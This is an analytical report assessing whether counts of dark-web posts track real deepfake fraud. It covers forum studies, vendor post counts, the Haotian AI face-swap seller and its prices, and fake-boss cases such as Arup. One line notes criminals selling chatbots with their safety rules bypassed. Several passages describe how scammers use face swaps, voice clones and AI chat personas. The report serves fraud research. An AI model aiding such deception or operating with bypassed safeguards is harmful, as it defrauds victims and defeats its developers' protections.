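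Loss figures are a slow way to test the effect of the posts because the FBI publishes each year's figures the following year. Its report for 2025 cannot show the effect of posts from 2026. Even a later rise in losses from business email compromise (BEC) would not show that deepfakes were the cause, because hacked mailboxes and false invoices could account for all of it.

Payment checks could stop the fraud even if Noreika is right about every earlier step. The FBI recommends a form of call-back check, which a better face swap doesn't make any easier to defeat. But Noreika observes that many employees find it daunting to double-check a request from someone in authority, especially when a deadline is close. The disagreement is therefore partly about how people behave at work, which a count of dark-web posts can't measure.

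## Whether counts of posts track criminal use

Three research teams have studied how criminals on underground forums talk about AI. All three found plenty of interest but far less evidence that criminals were using it in practice. None set out to study deepfakes specifically, so their choice of forums and search terms matters as much here as their conclusions.

### What the forum studies found

The Cambridge researchers who argue that criminals talk about generative AI more than they use it searched an academic archive of posts copied from criminal forums. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "generative", and kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and read 3,203 closely. One researcher went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

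They found that coding assistants saved time for criminals who could already program but did little for beginners. They looked for a market in AI tools that would run a criminal business, for example by managing infected computers or moving stolen money, and found none. Criminals had adopted AI mostly for work that was already repetitive, such as running social media bots that have to pass as people, filling websites with text to earn advertising money, and keeping up conversations with romance scam victims.

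Their findings on scams give NordStellar's reading some support. Romance scammers and sellers of fake sexual content used AI-made pictures, video and voices to keep more victims talking at once, or to make a better impression on a few who might pay more. They also discussed ways to get fake accounts past the identity checks on large social sites. Many talked about voice cloning, though they disagreed about how well it worked. In 2023, about three years before the increase NordStellar reported, one forum user was already offering deepfakes as a service, advertising fake nude pictures of any woman the customer chose at $1 each or $75 for 90.

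The team found little practical talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud, perhaps partly because its search terms did not include "deepfake", "face swap" or "voice clone". The search could have missed a seller who offered face swaps without writing "AI" or naming a chatbot. The sorting software did identify a topic on voice cloning and text-to-speech, which stayed small and steady. But in a test on boards devoted to AI, the software left 44% of threads unsorted, so the size it gives for any topic is a low estimate.

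The team later added data up to 10 July 2026, which covers all five months of NordStellar's 2026 count. They saw more demand for AI-related services, more scammers pretending to resell chatbot accounts, and rapid adoption of Claude for programming. They did not report a boom in deepfakes, but this is weak evidence against NordStellar's reported rise, because 548 of the 575 threads they selected from this period came through a filter designed to find talk about coding with AI.

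Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted words in 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from Dread, a large dark-web forum modelled on Reddit. The material dates from February 2018 to January 2026 and comes from nine communities concerned with fraud. The team assigned each community to a stage of the crime, from hacking tools and stolen data to "execution" and cashing out.

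They then searched for 32 AI-related terms and found 1,102 posts and comments that contained at least one, or 0.30% of the total. "ChatGPT" matched 375 times and "deepfake" 218 times. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the AI mentions, while the execution community had three and the cashing-out community five. Those last two communities are small, but at the average rate for Dread's fraud communities outside hacking, they would still have had about 24 mentions between them instead of eight.

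The study does not break down the 218 deepfake matches by community. But the two communities for forged documents had only 30 AI mentions in total, and execution and cashing out had eight. So if each post or comment counts once per term, at least 180 of the deepfake matches came from communities about hacking, stolen cards and general fraud methods. In those communities, people learn about tools and argue over them more than they use them.

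AI first came up in the execution community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the cashing-out community after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how long a new technique takes to move from discussion to operational use, and recommend watching the hacking communities for early warning. If they are right, a surge of deepfake talk in early 2026 could come a year or two before the attacks, so seeing few attacks now would not be very reassuring. But the estimate is very fragile, because it depends on the date of the first of three comments in one community and the first of five in the other, and a single earlier comment would have changed it.

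The word "execution" also overstates what the data can show. It is based on a board about banks, where members discuss security measures and what sets off fraud alarms. Someone who has talked a finance clerk into a transfer has no obvious reason to post about it there, and none of the nine communities is devoted to business email compromise (BEC).

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covered a wider range of forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers used the search tools of Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal sites and employs Paquette. Their query about AI and its malicious uses returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. They reviewed a summary of each and kept 163 threads, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

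They concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025. A small core of innovators was testing ideas and saw more promise in scams than in malware. The forums had sellers, and contributors discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Those six did not include DeepfakeSoft or DeepFaceLive, the two products whose names suggest deepfakes. Experienced members dismissed several of the better-known products as ordinary chatbots with their safety rules bypassed, or as swindles aimed at other criminals. This conclusion is easier to trust because Flare sells the same kind of monitoring as NordStellar and would gain from a more frightening one.

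A search tool built for this work returned 12,707 threads, and the people who checked them kept 163, or 1.3%. Much of the rest was relevant to other questions, since the researchers deliberately dropped threads about AI pornography, AI investment schemes and long lists of free tools. Still, the result shows that only a small share of what a search returns may concern a particular crime. NordStellar's 924 posts may include some about AI pornography, because AI pornography of real people is a kind of deepfake and NordStellar has not said whether it left such posts out.

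Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a later report from another security company, is broadly consistent with the academics' view. It describes criminals using AI to speed up routine jobs, such as drafting phishing messages, and showing less interest than expected in fully autonomous hacking systems.

### What a quiet forum can hide

These objections to NordStellar have good answers. Dread does not host sales, and Sundriyal and colleagues left out the communities that dark-web markets use for customer support because they wanted to study the exchange of knowledge. Their search was therefore unlikely to find many sellers. Posts that looked like offers, such as those on the forged-document boards, drew few replies, but the researchers presume that the business continued in private messages or through escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the buyer is satisfied.

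All three teams also sampled forums but not Telegram, where NordLayer found a growing share of cybercrime posts. If sellers of deepfakes prefer Telegram, the samples missed most of their posts.

Timing limits the studies too. Dupont and colleagues stopped collecting data in July 2025, the Cambridge team's main sample ends in December 2025, and the Dread data end in January 2026. A market that grew rapidly in spring 2026 would barely appear in any of them. The studies can show how criminals talked about AI before the rise and what an increase in talk might have meant then, but they cannot rule out a change afterwards.

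Dupont and colleagues point out that police and company analysts pose as criminals on these forums and have to post regularly to keep their cover, so an unknown share of the discussion comes from people studying it. Criminals with a profitable method also have good reason to keep it to themselves. Counts of posts can therefore include talk from people who aren't committing crimes and miss crimes that nobody discusses, which weakens the link between posts and use.

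Figures from the security company Group-IB suggest that attempted deepfake fraud can be common even when few posts mention it. Group-IB searched dark-web forums for posts mentioning "deepfake" and "KYC" and found just over 300 between 2022 and September 2025, or about seven a month. Over eight months of 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get past a single financial institution's identity checks with deepfake images, or about 1,000 a month. A handful of people running automated software could have made all of these attempts, and Group-IB sells fraud protection, which gives it a reason to emphasize the threat. Even so, anyone who judged the problem by the number of posts would have missed it almost entirely.

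Talk about a technique can even fall because the technique works. The Cambridge researchers found that threads about using AI to write articles for advertising websites peaked early and then declined steadily. They suggest that members had shared their methods, got them working and no longer needed to ask. There may be a similar pattern in the Dread data. Posts about AI drew no more comments than other posts in the hacking community, where the subject was familiar, but a median of eight against four in the stolen-data communities, where it was still rare. Criminals seem to talk most about a tool while it is new to them, so a sudden burst of posts is better evidence that a tool is new to them than that they depend on it.

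Chatbots have also made posts easier to write. In both the Cambridge sample and that of Dupont and colleagues, forum members complained about large amounts of text that other members had plainly generated with a chatbot, often to build a reputation. The number of posts on any subject is therefore a worse measure of human interest in 2026 than it was in 2022.

A small minority of users write a large share of the posts. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts produced 48.4% of the posts and comments, and 89 of the 50,761 accounts produced 6.8%. If a few of these users take up a new subject, the number of posts about it can jump while the number of criminals interested in it hardly changes.

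### Rival counts of the same trade

NordStellar is one of several companies that publish counts of criminal posts about AI, and their totals differ widely. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, found 38 "AI utility posts" in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. The *AI Threat Report* (2026) from Flashpoint, which sells intelligence on criminal sites, gives 8.8 million posts about AI and crime for September 2026 and 17.4 million for October. The table lists these counts with NordStellar's figure and two from Group-IB.

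| Company | What it counted | Period | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-IB | Dark-web posts mentioning "deepfake" and "KYC" | 2022 to September 2025 | about 7 |
| NordStellar | Posts about deepfakes on forums and monitored Telegram channels | January to May 2026 | about 185 |
| Halcyon | Posts selling AI tools, including stolen chatbot accounts | February 2026 | 1,486 |
| Group-IB | Messages about AI tools for crime | recent years | about 25,000 |
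| Flashpoint | Posts about beating identity checks with AI, including deepfakes | October 2026 | 1,038,118 |
| Flashpoint | Posts about AI and crime | October 2026 | 17,412,884 |

The two Group-IB figures show how much a count depends on the search terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* reports that the company's analysts found about 300,000 messages a year on AI tools for criminal purposes, up from fewer than 50,000 a year between 2020 and 2022. The lower figure, about 80 posts a year, includes only posts that mention deepfakes and identity checks, so both figures can be right.

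The number of sources each company monitors also affects its count. In November 2025, according to Dupont and colleagues, Flare was collecting from 170 forums, 29 marketplaces and more than 87,000 Telegram channels, about 46 times NordLayer's 1,890 channels. Multiplying NordStellar's 185 posts a month by 46 would give several thousand, far fewer than the million that Flashpoint counted for identity checks alone.

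Repeated advertisements could easily make up the rest. Flashpoint warns that sellers often post the same advertisement across many channels, and that its post counts do not represent distinct offers or people. A bot that posted an advertisement in 50 Telegram channels every ten minutes would produce 7,200 posts a day, or about 223,000 over October. Five sellers using such bots would account for all the identity-check posts in that month's count. Nobody outside the company knows how many sellers there really are.

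An advertisement also does not prove that the seller has anything to sell. Group-IB examined Chinese-language sources that advertise stolen company data on Telegram and dark-web forums, often in large volumes over short periods. In its past analyses, most of the claims involved data that was invented or recycled from old breaches. A deepfake seller could likewise advertise a service that doesn't exist, and a buyer who paid in cryptocurrency would have little hope of a refund.

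Halcyon reported a 39-fold rise in two months, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. The company searched Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. Its category included chatbots without safety rules, deepfakes for beating identity checks, AI-assisted malware, and hacked accounts on ordinary AI services, which made up the largest group. A few sellers with a batch of stolen chatbot accounts could have produced most of the increase without any change in the supply of deepfakes. NordLayer also reported a rise in criminal talk about AI that February, but of only 44%.

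Large monthly swings seem to be normal in such counts. Flashpoint's count of posts about beating identity checks nearly tripled in two months, from 394,567 in July 2026 to 751,644 in August and 1,171,914 in September. It then fell by 11% in October, while the company's total for AI and crime almost doubled. Flashpoint says that it changes its search queries as the subject develops, but not how much of any rise comes from those changes. NordStellar compared five-month and twelve-month totals, which smooths out some of the noise, but its threefold rise from a base of 55 posts a month is still less remarkable than it sounds.

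The companies do agree that criminal talk about AI has grown, which is some evidence of a real increase because they watch different sources and search for different words. The most useful figure may come from Group-IB, which counted the distinct usernames behind its 300-odd posts and reported a 52% increase for 2025. A seller can open several accounts, but counting usernames at least avoids treating repeated posts from one account as separate sellers. The figure suggests that the trade was growing quickly before 2026, though much more slowly than the post counts.

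### Ransomware and phishing as a test

NordStellar counted posts about five other criminal services in the same way. If the number of posts reliably tracks criminal activity, it should do so for those services too. This can be checked for ransomware, because there are decent independent records of the crime.

In 2025, NordStellar's count of posts about ransomware as a service fell by 9%, but ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 14%, from 3,156 to 3,611 according to CU Times. Complaints are an imperfect measure because they come mostly from American victims who chose to report, and the FBI notes that its online total leaves out companies that go straight to a field office. The FBI also calls its figure for ransomware losses artificially low, because some victims report no amount and the total does not normally include lost business or repairs. Complaints are therefore a better guide than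 losses here, but the 14% rise could partly reflect a greater willingness to report.

Counts of the victims named by ransomware gangs are a better measure of crime than counts of forum posts, because each listing is a claim about a particular attack on a particular organisation. Many gangs run "leak sites" on the dark web, where they name victims and threaten to publish their files. Searchlight Cyber's *Ransomware Groups Claimed Record Number of Victims in 2025* (2026) counted 7,458 victims on these sites in 2025, 30% more than in 2024 and the highest total on record. Leak sites miss victims who pay before the gang names them, and gangs sometimes exaggerate.

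NordStellar's own figures show that posts about a crime can fall while the crime itself rises. In 2025, the company found 9% less talk about ransomware services, but it also recorded 45% more ransomware attacks, according to BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks showed a 45 percent increase in 2025*. December had 1,004 recorded incidents, a two-year record.

Posts about ransomware services may reflect how gangs look for partners more than how many companies they attack. A gang that already has enough partners to carry out its attacks doesn't need to advertise for more, and a forum that attracts the police is a bad place to recruit.

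The figures for early 2026 are harder to interpret. Posts about ransomware services ran at about 1.2 times their average monthly rate for 2025. NordStellar (2026) recorded 2,283 ransomware incidents from January to March, 21.5% fewer than in the previous quarter. That quarter was a record, so attacks could fall well below it and still be at or above the 2025 average. The drop is therefore not clear evidence of another mismatch between posts and attacks. A fair comparison would use the same months and baseline for both.

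The figures for phishing are less clear, and they are weak evidence either way. NordStellar's count of posts about phishing services fell by 24% in 2025, while the losses that victims of phishing and spoofing reported to the FBI roughly tripled, to $215.8 million. But phishing complaints to the FBI also fell slightly that year, to 191,561. A few very large thefts can sharply raise total losses, and the FBI files many of the costliest results of phishing under other headings, such as business email compromise.

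This leaves one fairly clear failure of the indicator, in one category over one year, which is much too little to estimate how often posts mislead. It also concerns the less important half of NordStellar's claim, because the ransomware figures show that crime can rise while talk falls. The worry about deepfakes is that talk might rise while crime does not, and a fall in ransomware posts can't show how often that happens. The company's method note also refers to sustained high volume, not to year-on-year changes. The ransomware case is a reason to doubt that 39% more posts, or three times as many a month, show that the market has grown by a similar amount, even if one accepts that thousands of posts a year about a service show that a market for it exists.

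### Signals closer to the crime

In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Benoît Dupont, the criminologist who led the study of 163 threads, proposed measuring what share of the criminal products on sale claim to use AI. Sellers have no reason to hide the claim, since it helps them compete, and a rising share could show when the trade was leaving the experimental phase. He added that "advertising does not mean adoption".

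As with NordStellar's six categories, a share of offers is less distorted than a total when a company watches more channels. It also holds steady when sellers repeat their offers, as long as deepfake sellers do so no more than others. The rise in deepfakes' share of NordStellar's posts is only a crude version of this measure, because those posts include questions and gossip as well as offers.

Dupont's other suggestions don't rely on forums. They include the number of scams that victims report, the number of fraudulent calls and messages that defenders intercept, how sophisticated and well coordinated these are, and how fast new accounts appear on the platforms that scammers use. Each of these measures records something a criminal did to a target, but victims' reports arrive late, and intercepted calls aren't labelled to show whether a machine produced the voice.

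Dupont also expects fraudsters to profit from AI sooner than malware writers will, partly because organisations increasingly use AI to defend themselves, while individuals have little such protection. If so, the first solid evidence that more talk has led to more use should come from scams on individuals. Identity checks could also provide evidence, because a bank's software logs every application and can flag and count faked images, as it did for the lender with 8,065 attempts. A video call between a finance clerk and a false executive usually passes through no such filter, and if the clerk hangs up before sending any money, the attempt may leave no record.

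## What deepfake sellers offer and who buys it

Investigators have traced some payments to one seller, a face-swap business called Haotian AI. Such sales are better evidence of a market than posts are. Researchers know most other sellers only from their advertisements.

### Goods and prices

Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) lists typical prices from the company's own dark-web investigations, which ran to September 2025.

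| What the buyer gets | Price | Can it respond on a live call? |
|---|---|---|
| A ready-made identity, with photos and documents | $5–15 | No |
| A fake photo or video, made to order | $10–50 | No |
| A subscription to an ordinary voice-cloning service | under $10 a month | Only with extra work |
| Voice software for fraudulent call centres | $1,000–3,000 | Yes, by voice |
| Rented live face-swap software with technical support | $1,000–10,000 | Yes, on video |

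The first two are finished products that the buyer needs no software to use. Anton Ushakov, who leads a cybercrime investigation unit at Group-IB, called such ready-made kits "a commodity", according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Group-IB says that ten seconds of audio is enough for a convincing voice clone, and that ordinary services make one for less than $10 a month. The criminal products cost a hundred times more because they include scripts, a system for placing and answering calls, and sometimes software that follows the conversation and suggests what the scammer should say next. A criminal who wants one executive's voice for one phone call doesn't need most of that, and may never deal with a criminal seller.

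Live face swapping is the most expensive of these goods. Software that puts a boss's face on a live call starts at about $1,000, and the price depends mainly on how much support the buyer wants. Group-IB has advertised its findings with the line "AI crimeware for the price of a Netflix subscription", which is fair for a fake identity or a cloned voice but not for live face swapping. In a separate summary of its research, Group-IB calls live deepfakes an emerging "niche" and reports that underground markets recruit "AI video actors" for them.

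### Haotian AI and its customers' money

Haotian, a Chinese-language business that appeared around 2021, sells face-swapping software. WIRED's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025) describes it as a desktop program that works with WhatsApp, WeChat and similar services and has up to 50 settings for details such as cheekbone size. The company promoted the program, announced new versions and gave technical help through a public Telegram channel with more than 20,000 subscribers. WIRED and the researchers it consulted found that Haotian had been marketing to romance and investment scammers in Southeast Asia.

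Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, examined four wallets linked to Haotian for WIRED. The wallets had received at least $3.9 million, some of it from wallets linked to alleged fraud and other crimes. Almost half of the payments were tied to a scam marketplace under US sanctions.

That description fits Huione Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace where merchants sold scammers stolen data, money-laundering services and ready-made websites. It belonged to a Cambodian conglomerate, Huione Group, and took in more than $31 billion before it closed, according to Elliptic. A second tracing company, Chainalysis, found extensive transactions between Haotian's wallets and Huione's payments arm.

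The Huione connection makes it very likely that some of Haotian's customers are scammers, but doesn't show which scams they run. Huione's payments arm also had physical outlets across Cambodia, where Haotian is based, so some of Haotian's dealings with Huione may simply reflect how local businesses moved money.

Haotian's income is small for this industry. Chainalysis estimates it at just over $4 million since October 2023, less than one dollar for every 7,000 that passed through Huione Guarantee. Huxiu's *“崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, estimates that nearly 2,000 people have bought the software. Dividing $4 million by the basic price of $1,998 a year gives about that number. There may be far fewer customers, because anyone who renewed counts twice and some buyers probably paid for more expensive packages. At $10,000, the top price Group-IB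 reports, $4 million would be only 400 sales. But a single customer could be a compound with hundreds of workers, and Haotian may have wallets that nobody has traced.

Even 2,000 buyers would be only a tenth of the Telegram channel's subscribers, so most of the audience seems to have been watching without paying.

### The test on Microsoft Teams

The journalist Joseph Cox bought a copy of the software and described the result in *‘HELLO BOSS’* (404 Media, May 2026). ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-scam nonprofit whose founder had supplied evidence for the article, later published a full translation, *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

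Buying the software took weeks. Cox wrote to Haotian through an online translator, and its staff first wanted proof that he had a powerful enough gaming computer. The price was $1,998 a year, plus $498 for each custom face, payable in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. A technician then installed everything remotely in a few minutes on a computer belonging to Tom Cross of GetReal Security, which works on detecting deepfakes. Cox sent selfies, and the custom face was ready the same day.

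The first attempt failed badly. Cross sat in a dim hotel room and wore Cox's face, which looked stretched and pasted on. Haotian's support staff explained that the software replaces only the facial features, so the person at the camera needs a face of roughly the right shape. Cox tried again with Cross's colleague Ian McGrew, whose face was a closer match. McGrew joined a Microsoft Teams call from a Starbucks, using public Wi-Fi, and the fake was good enough to shock Cox.

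The fake held up through a pinched cheek, a covered nose and a stroked chin, gestures that make many other face swaps slip. It failed when McGrew spread his fingers in front of it, and the eyes bulged once as his fingers came near them. Haotian's advertisements look smoother, but an employee on a work call would have little reason to ask a senior executive to wave at the camera.

Cross also examined the program's files and found several widely used AI libraries, including a face-swapping model that the company InsightFace releases for research only. Haotian therefore seems to be selling a package built largely from software that anyone can download for free.

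Customers pay mostly for help. Haotian's staff install the program, make the custom faces, connect it to each calling service and answer questions in a private chat group. They will also visit customers in parts of Cambodia. This labour, which Hughes and colleagues describe in their account of how criminal tools turn into services, supports NordStellar's claim that deepfake services let unskilled criminals do what they could not do alone. It also makes the business harder to expand than one selling a program that customers could download, because each new customer takes up a technician's time.

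### Action against the seller and its marketplaces

Haotian's main Telegram channel and some related accounts became inaccessible in December 2025, after WIRED asked Telegram about them. Telegram declined to comment and did not say whether it had removed them. Haotian kept selling and updating the software, and in April 2026 it announced a product for defeating identity checks, with a free trial.

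Haotian's income does not appear to have risen in those months. According to ChongLuaDao's translation, Chainalysis found that the wallet Cox paid into had received just over $253,000 since 6 January. That is about $63,000 a month over roughly four months, whereas all of Haotian's known wallets together had averaged about $130,000 a month since October 2023. NordStellar counted its tripling of deepfake posts over almost exactly the same period. This is one of the few available comparisons between posts and a seller's receipts, but it is far from conclusive, because Haotian may have been using other wallets and may have lost customers to competitors when it lost the channel.

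Haotian has competitors. Group-IB tracks a second Chinese-language seller, Chenxin AI, which charges about as much as Haotian and has more than 4,000 subscribers. Cox found three other competitors. UN officials have identified over ten face-swapping tools that criminals in Southeast Asia may be using.

No government appears to have announced charges or sanctions against Haotian or the people behind it. Erin West, a former US prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Cox that prosecutors would have to prove that the seller knew its customers were scammers or deliberately ignored the fact. Face swapping itself is legal, but Haotian's product for defeating identity checks would probably make this easier to prove because it has few honest uses.

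Prosecutors have had more success against sellers of fake documents. The creator of OnlyFake, a site that produced realistic images of driving licences and passports, pleaded guilty in the United States about two years after 404 Media exposed the business.

Crackdowns have hurt the marketplaces more than the sellers. Telegram closed Huione Guarantee in May 2025, the US Treasury cut Huione Group off from the American financial system, and Britain sanctioned a rival marketplace, Xinbi. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that Huione's subsidiaries used. These measures make it harder for sellers to find customers and get paid, but Haotian was still taking orders nearly a year after Huione Guarantee closed.

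Cambodia has raided many scam compounds, but The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports hardly any arrests of the well-connected people whom the United States has linked to them. China's police say they are also pursuing groups that supply the technology, He Liang reports in *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026). In the first half of 2026, they carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services and took action over 30 times, with penalties ranging from warnings to closure. Such inspections can reach companies that operate openly in China, but not sellers in Cambodia who take orders on Telegram.

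### Who buys

The buyers of live face swaps appear to be mainly romance and investment scammers. WIRED's findings about Haotian's marketing support this, Group-IB says most buyers are large scam enterprises, and home visits in Cambodia would make little sense for other customers. The scam compounds are accustomed to buying software. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by the research group C4ADS working with the Associated Press, describes obscure companies that build ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into programs for running scams.

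Huxiu describes an Indian man who was trafficked to a compound in Myanmar and had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. He contacted about 50,000 people in a month and chatted with more than a hundred in a shift, pasting in replies written by a chatbot. Victims are likely to ask for a video call only once they are well into the deception, so a compound needs far fewer people using face-swap software than people typing messages.

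Scammers can also meet that request without a deepfake service such as Haotian, if they can hire real people cheaply enough. Huxiu's *杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* (2026) summarises an investigation by the AI company Anthropic into a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters on those apps chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to continue. When a user wanted a video call, part-time human workers took it.

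People who defeat identity checks seem to dominate the cheaper end of the market. Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts with faked images at one lender, where it identified 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices. If those devices made all the attempts, they averaged about 90 each, which suggests a fairly small number of heavy users.

Police in Jiaozhou, in eastern China, broke up a gang that worked on a larger scale. According to Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026), its members bought stolen personal data for 5 to 10 yuan a person, turned the ID photos into videos of blinking, moving faces, and used these to register accounts on social media and video sites. They sold more than 80,000 accounts, many at 30 to 50 yuan each, to buyers who wanted to advertise foreign gambling and pornography. Police arrested 14 people. The gang made its own deepfakes with foreign AI tools instead of using a service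 like Haotian's. Its buyers may never have seen a deepfake, since they received working accounts.

There is much less evidence that fake-boss fraudsters buy from these sellers. Haotian's software runs on Teams and Zoom, which companies use every day, and its custom faces could be anyone's. While helping Cox, its staff sent a picture of a WhatsApp call bearing the logo of the Washington, DC police, so they were plainly thinking of impersonating authorities. But neither WIRED nor Cox connected a Haotian customer with a fake-boss attack. The payment tracing can't make that connection either, because it shows which wallets sent money but not what the senders did with the software.

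By September 2026, Chinese police had solved more than 300 fraud cases that involved AI face swapping, with over 500 million yuan at stake, according to Huxiu. That is an average of roughly 1.7 million yuan, or about $240,000, per case. The totals don't show how many cases involved faked bosses rather than faked lovers or relatives.

### One boss's face or any plausible face

Almost any attractive face will do for a romance scam, so the scammer can pick one from the seller's library that suits whoever will sit at the camera, then build the profile around it. Some scammers instead impersonate a specific person. TEHTRIS's *Deepfake-as-a-Service* (2025) describes a Frenchwoman who sent nearly €830,000 to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt.

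In an identity check, the face has to match a document. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) explains that the document may be stolen or made by AI. A criminal can use any face with an invented document, but a stolen one requires a particular face. If that identity doesn't work, the criminal can try another, because nobody at the bank knows the applicant.

A fake-boss fraudster has no such choice, because the employee expects one person and may speak to that person every week. Haotian charges only $498 for a custom face on top of a $1,998 subscription, and most executives have suitable photos online. It is harder to find someone with a similar face shape who can also speak the right language, use a clone of the boss's voice and talk plausibly about the company. This preparation can be used against only one company, and usually for only one attempt.

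Fraudsters can make this easier by impersonating someone the victim knows only from a screen. In the Singapore case with the faked officials, the victim lost US$3.8 million after a Zoom call with a fake prime minister (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise*). A regional manager who has never met the group's chief executive is in a similar position.

Fake-boss fraudsters also have a stronger reason to buy than romance scammers, because they need one particular face. A romance scammer can hire an attractive stranger for the video call, but a gang that wants the boss to appear and answer questions has to use a deepfake. Otherwise it has to keep the boss off camera, as fraudsters did for years with email and still pictures.

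### A year's subscription against one successful fraud

The table compares Haotian's yearly price with what one successful scam of each type brings in, at about seven yuan to the dollar. The price in the fake-boss row includes one custom face.

| Fraud | Software for a year | Takings from one success | Cost compared with takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | $1,998 | about $212,000 | 0.9% |
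| Romance scam | $1,998 | about $16,000 | 12% |
| Sale of a falsely verified account | $1,998 | $4–7 | 280 to 470 times |
| Fake-boss scam | $2,496 | about $243,000 | 1% |

The investment figure is an average from a Cambodia-based scheme with at least 174 American victims and $36.9 million in transfers (Greig, 2026, *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds*). The romance figure comes from a Shanghai case in which, according to Huxiu, 15 people lost 1.71 million yuan within a year to a gang that attracted them with AI-made videos of women. The account prices are those of the Jiaozhou gang. The fake-boss figure is the smallest company loss that Group-IB lists, from a British energy firm whose chief executive obeyed a cloned voice on the phone. The largest losses on its list are in the tens of millions.

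None of these criminals is known to have used Haotian, and the caller in the energy firm fraud didn't need a fake face. The comparison shows only whether the price would be a serious obstacle. For three of the four frauds, one success would more than cover the subscription. An account seller would have to sell hundreds of accounts first. The gang that sold 80,000 could easily have done that, but its reported profit of just over 600,000 yuan was only about 7.5 yuan an account. At that margin, it would take nearly 1,900 accounts to pay for the subscription, so cheap homemade videos make more sense.

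The table leaves out most of what a fraud costs. The criminals also need a powerful computer, someone to sit at the camera, weeks of conversation or a hacked mailbox, and people who move the money for a share of it. The table includes only frauds that worked and were discovered, so it omits the failed attempts that a gang also pays for. A romance scammer can use one subscription on many victims, while a fake-boss gang pays for a new face each time.

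It also attributes the whole theft to the deepfake, although some victims would have paid without it. The software's value to a buyer depends on how much it improves the odds. Suppose a fake-boss gang makes one attempt a year, stands to gain $243,000 and would succeed 5% of the time with email alone. The face swap pays for itself if it raises the chance of success to just over 6%. If the gang made ten attempts, each impersonating a different boss, the software would cost $6,978 and would need to improve the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points per attempt.

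The price of face swaps was probably not what kept fake-boss gangs from using them, and a further fall in price would give them little new reason to start. Better support from sellers might persuade them if it included help with the parts they find difficult, such as supplying an actor who can pass for the boss.

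## Fake-boss attacks with deepfakes on record

Investigators who followed payments to the face-swap seller Haotian AI found links to online scams, but none to a fake-boss gang. Another way to look for a link is to start with attacks on companies and trace where the criminals got their tools, but few victims have said enough for this to work. The evidence that criminals used a deepfake at all also varies. In some cases, the police or the company confirmed it. In others, prosecutors have alleged it but not yet proved it, or the claim comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

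### The Arup meeting

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. It concerned a "confidential transaction", according to Dezeen. The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reported, and joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

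He learned of the fraud only when he spoke to head office. The Hong Kong police received a report on 29 January, after the money had gone, and announced the case a few days later without naming the company. In May, Arup identified itself as the victim and said that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The police and Arup agree on what happened, which makes this one of the best-confirmed cases.

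Baron Chan, the police officer who briefed reporters, said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, but that the criminals had recorded the video beforehand and it included no dialogue with him (Hong Kong Free Press (2024)). By that account, the call did not involve a live face swap, which would have been technically harder. The criminals could give an order in a recording, but they probably sent the employee the details of the 15 payments to five accounts in writing.

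Accounts differ on where the criminals got their material. Chan told reporters that they took video and audio of the executives from YouTube, while Construction Management cites the police as saying the criminals used past video conferences. Both accounts would be true if some of Arup's online meetings were on YouTube. Getting private recordings would have required access to the company, and Arup said the criminals had not compromised its internal systems.

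Nobody has reported recovering any of the money, and the police had made no arrests when they announced the case. It is unclear whether a second person at Arup had to approve the transfers, and so had up to 15 chances to stop them.

### A finance director in Singapore

The Singapore police published a more detailed timeline of a similar attack in 2025. On 24 March a finance director at a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. The impostor told him to join a video conference two days later about restructuring the regional business, and to contact a partner at a law firm. The supposed partner phoned him, stressed that the project was confidential and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

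The next day, the scammers told him the meeting would take place immediately, a day early. On the Zoom call he saw deepfakes of the chief executive and others. The police do not explain the change of date, but it left him less time to mention the meeting to a colleague.

On 26 March he sent over US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another local company's account, which the scammers controlled. They moved about US$494,000 of it to Hong Kong. He realised what had happened only when they asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March. He alerted HSBC, which told Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre at once. By 28 March, Hong Kong police had frozen the money there and Singapore police had seized the US$5,000 or so left in the local account, securing the company's entire loss, according to the Singapore Police Force.

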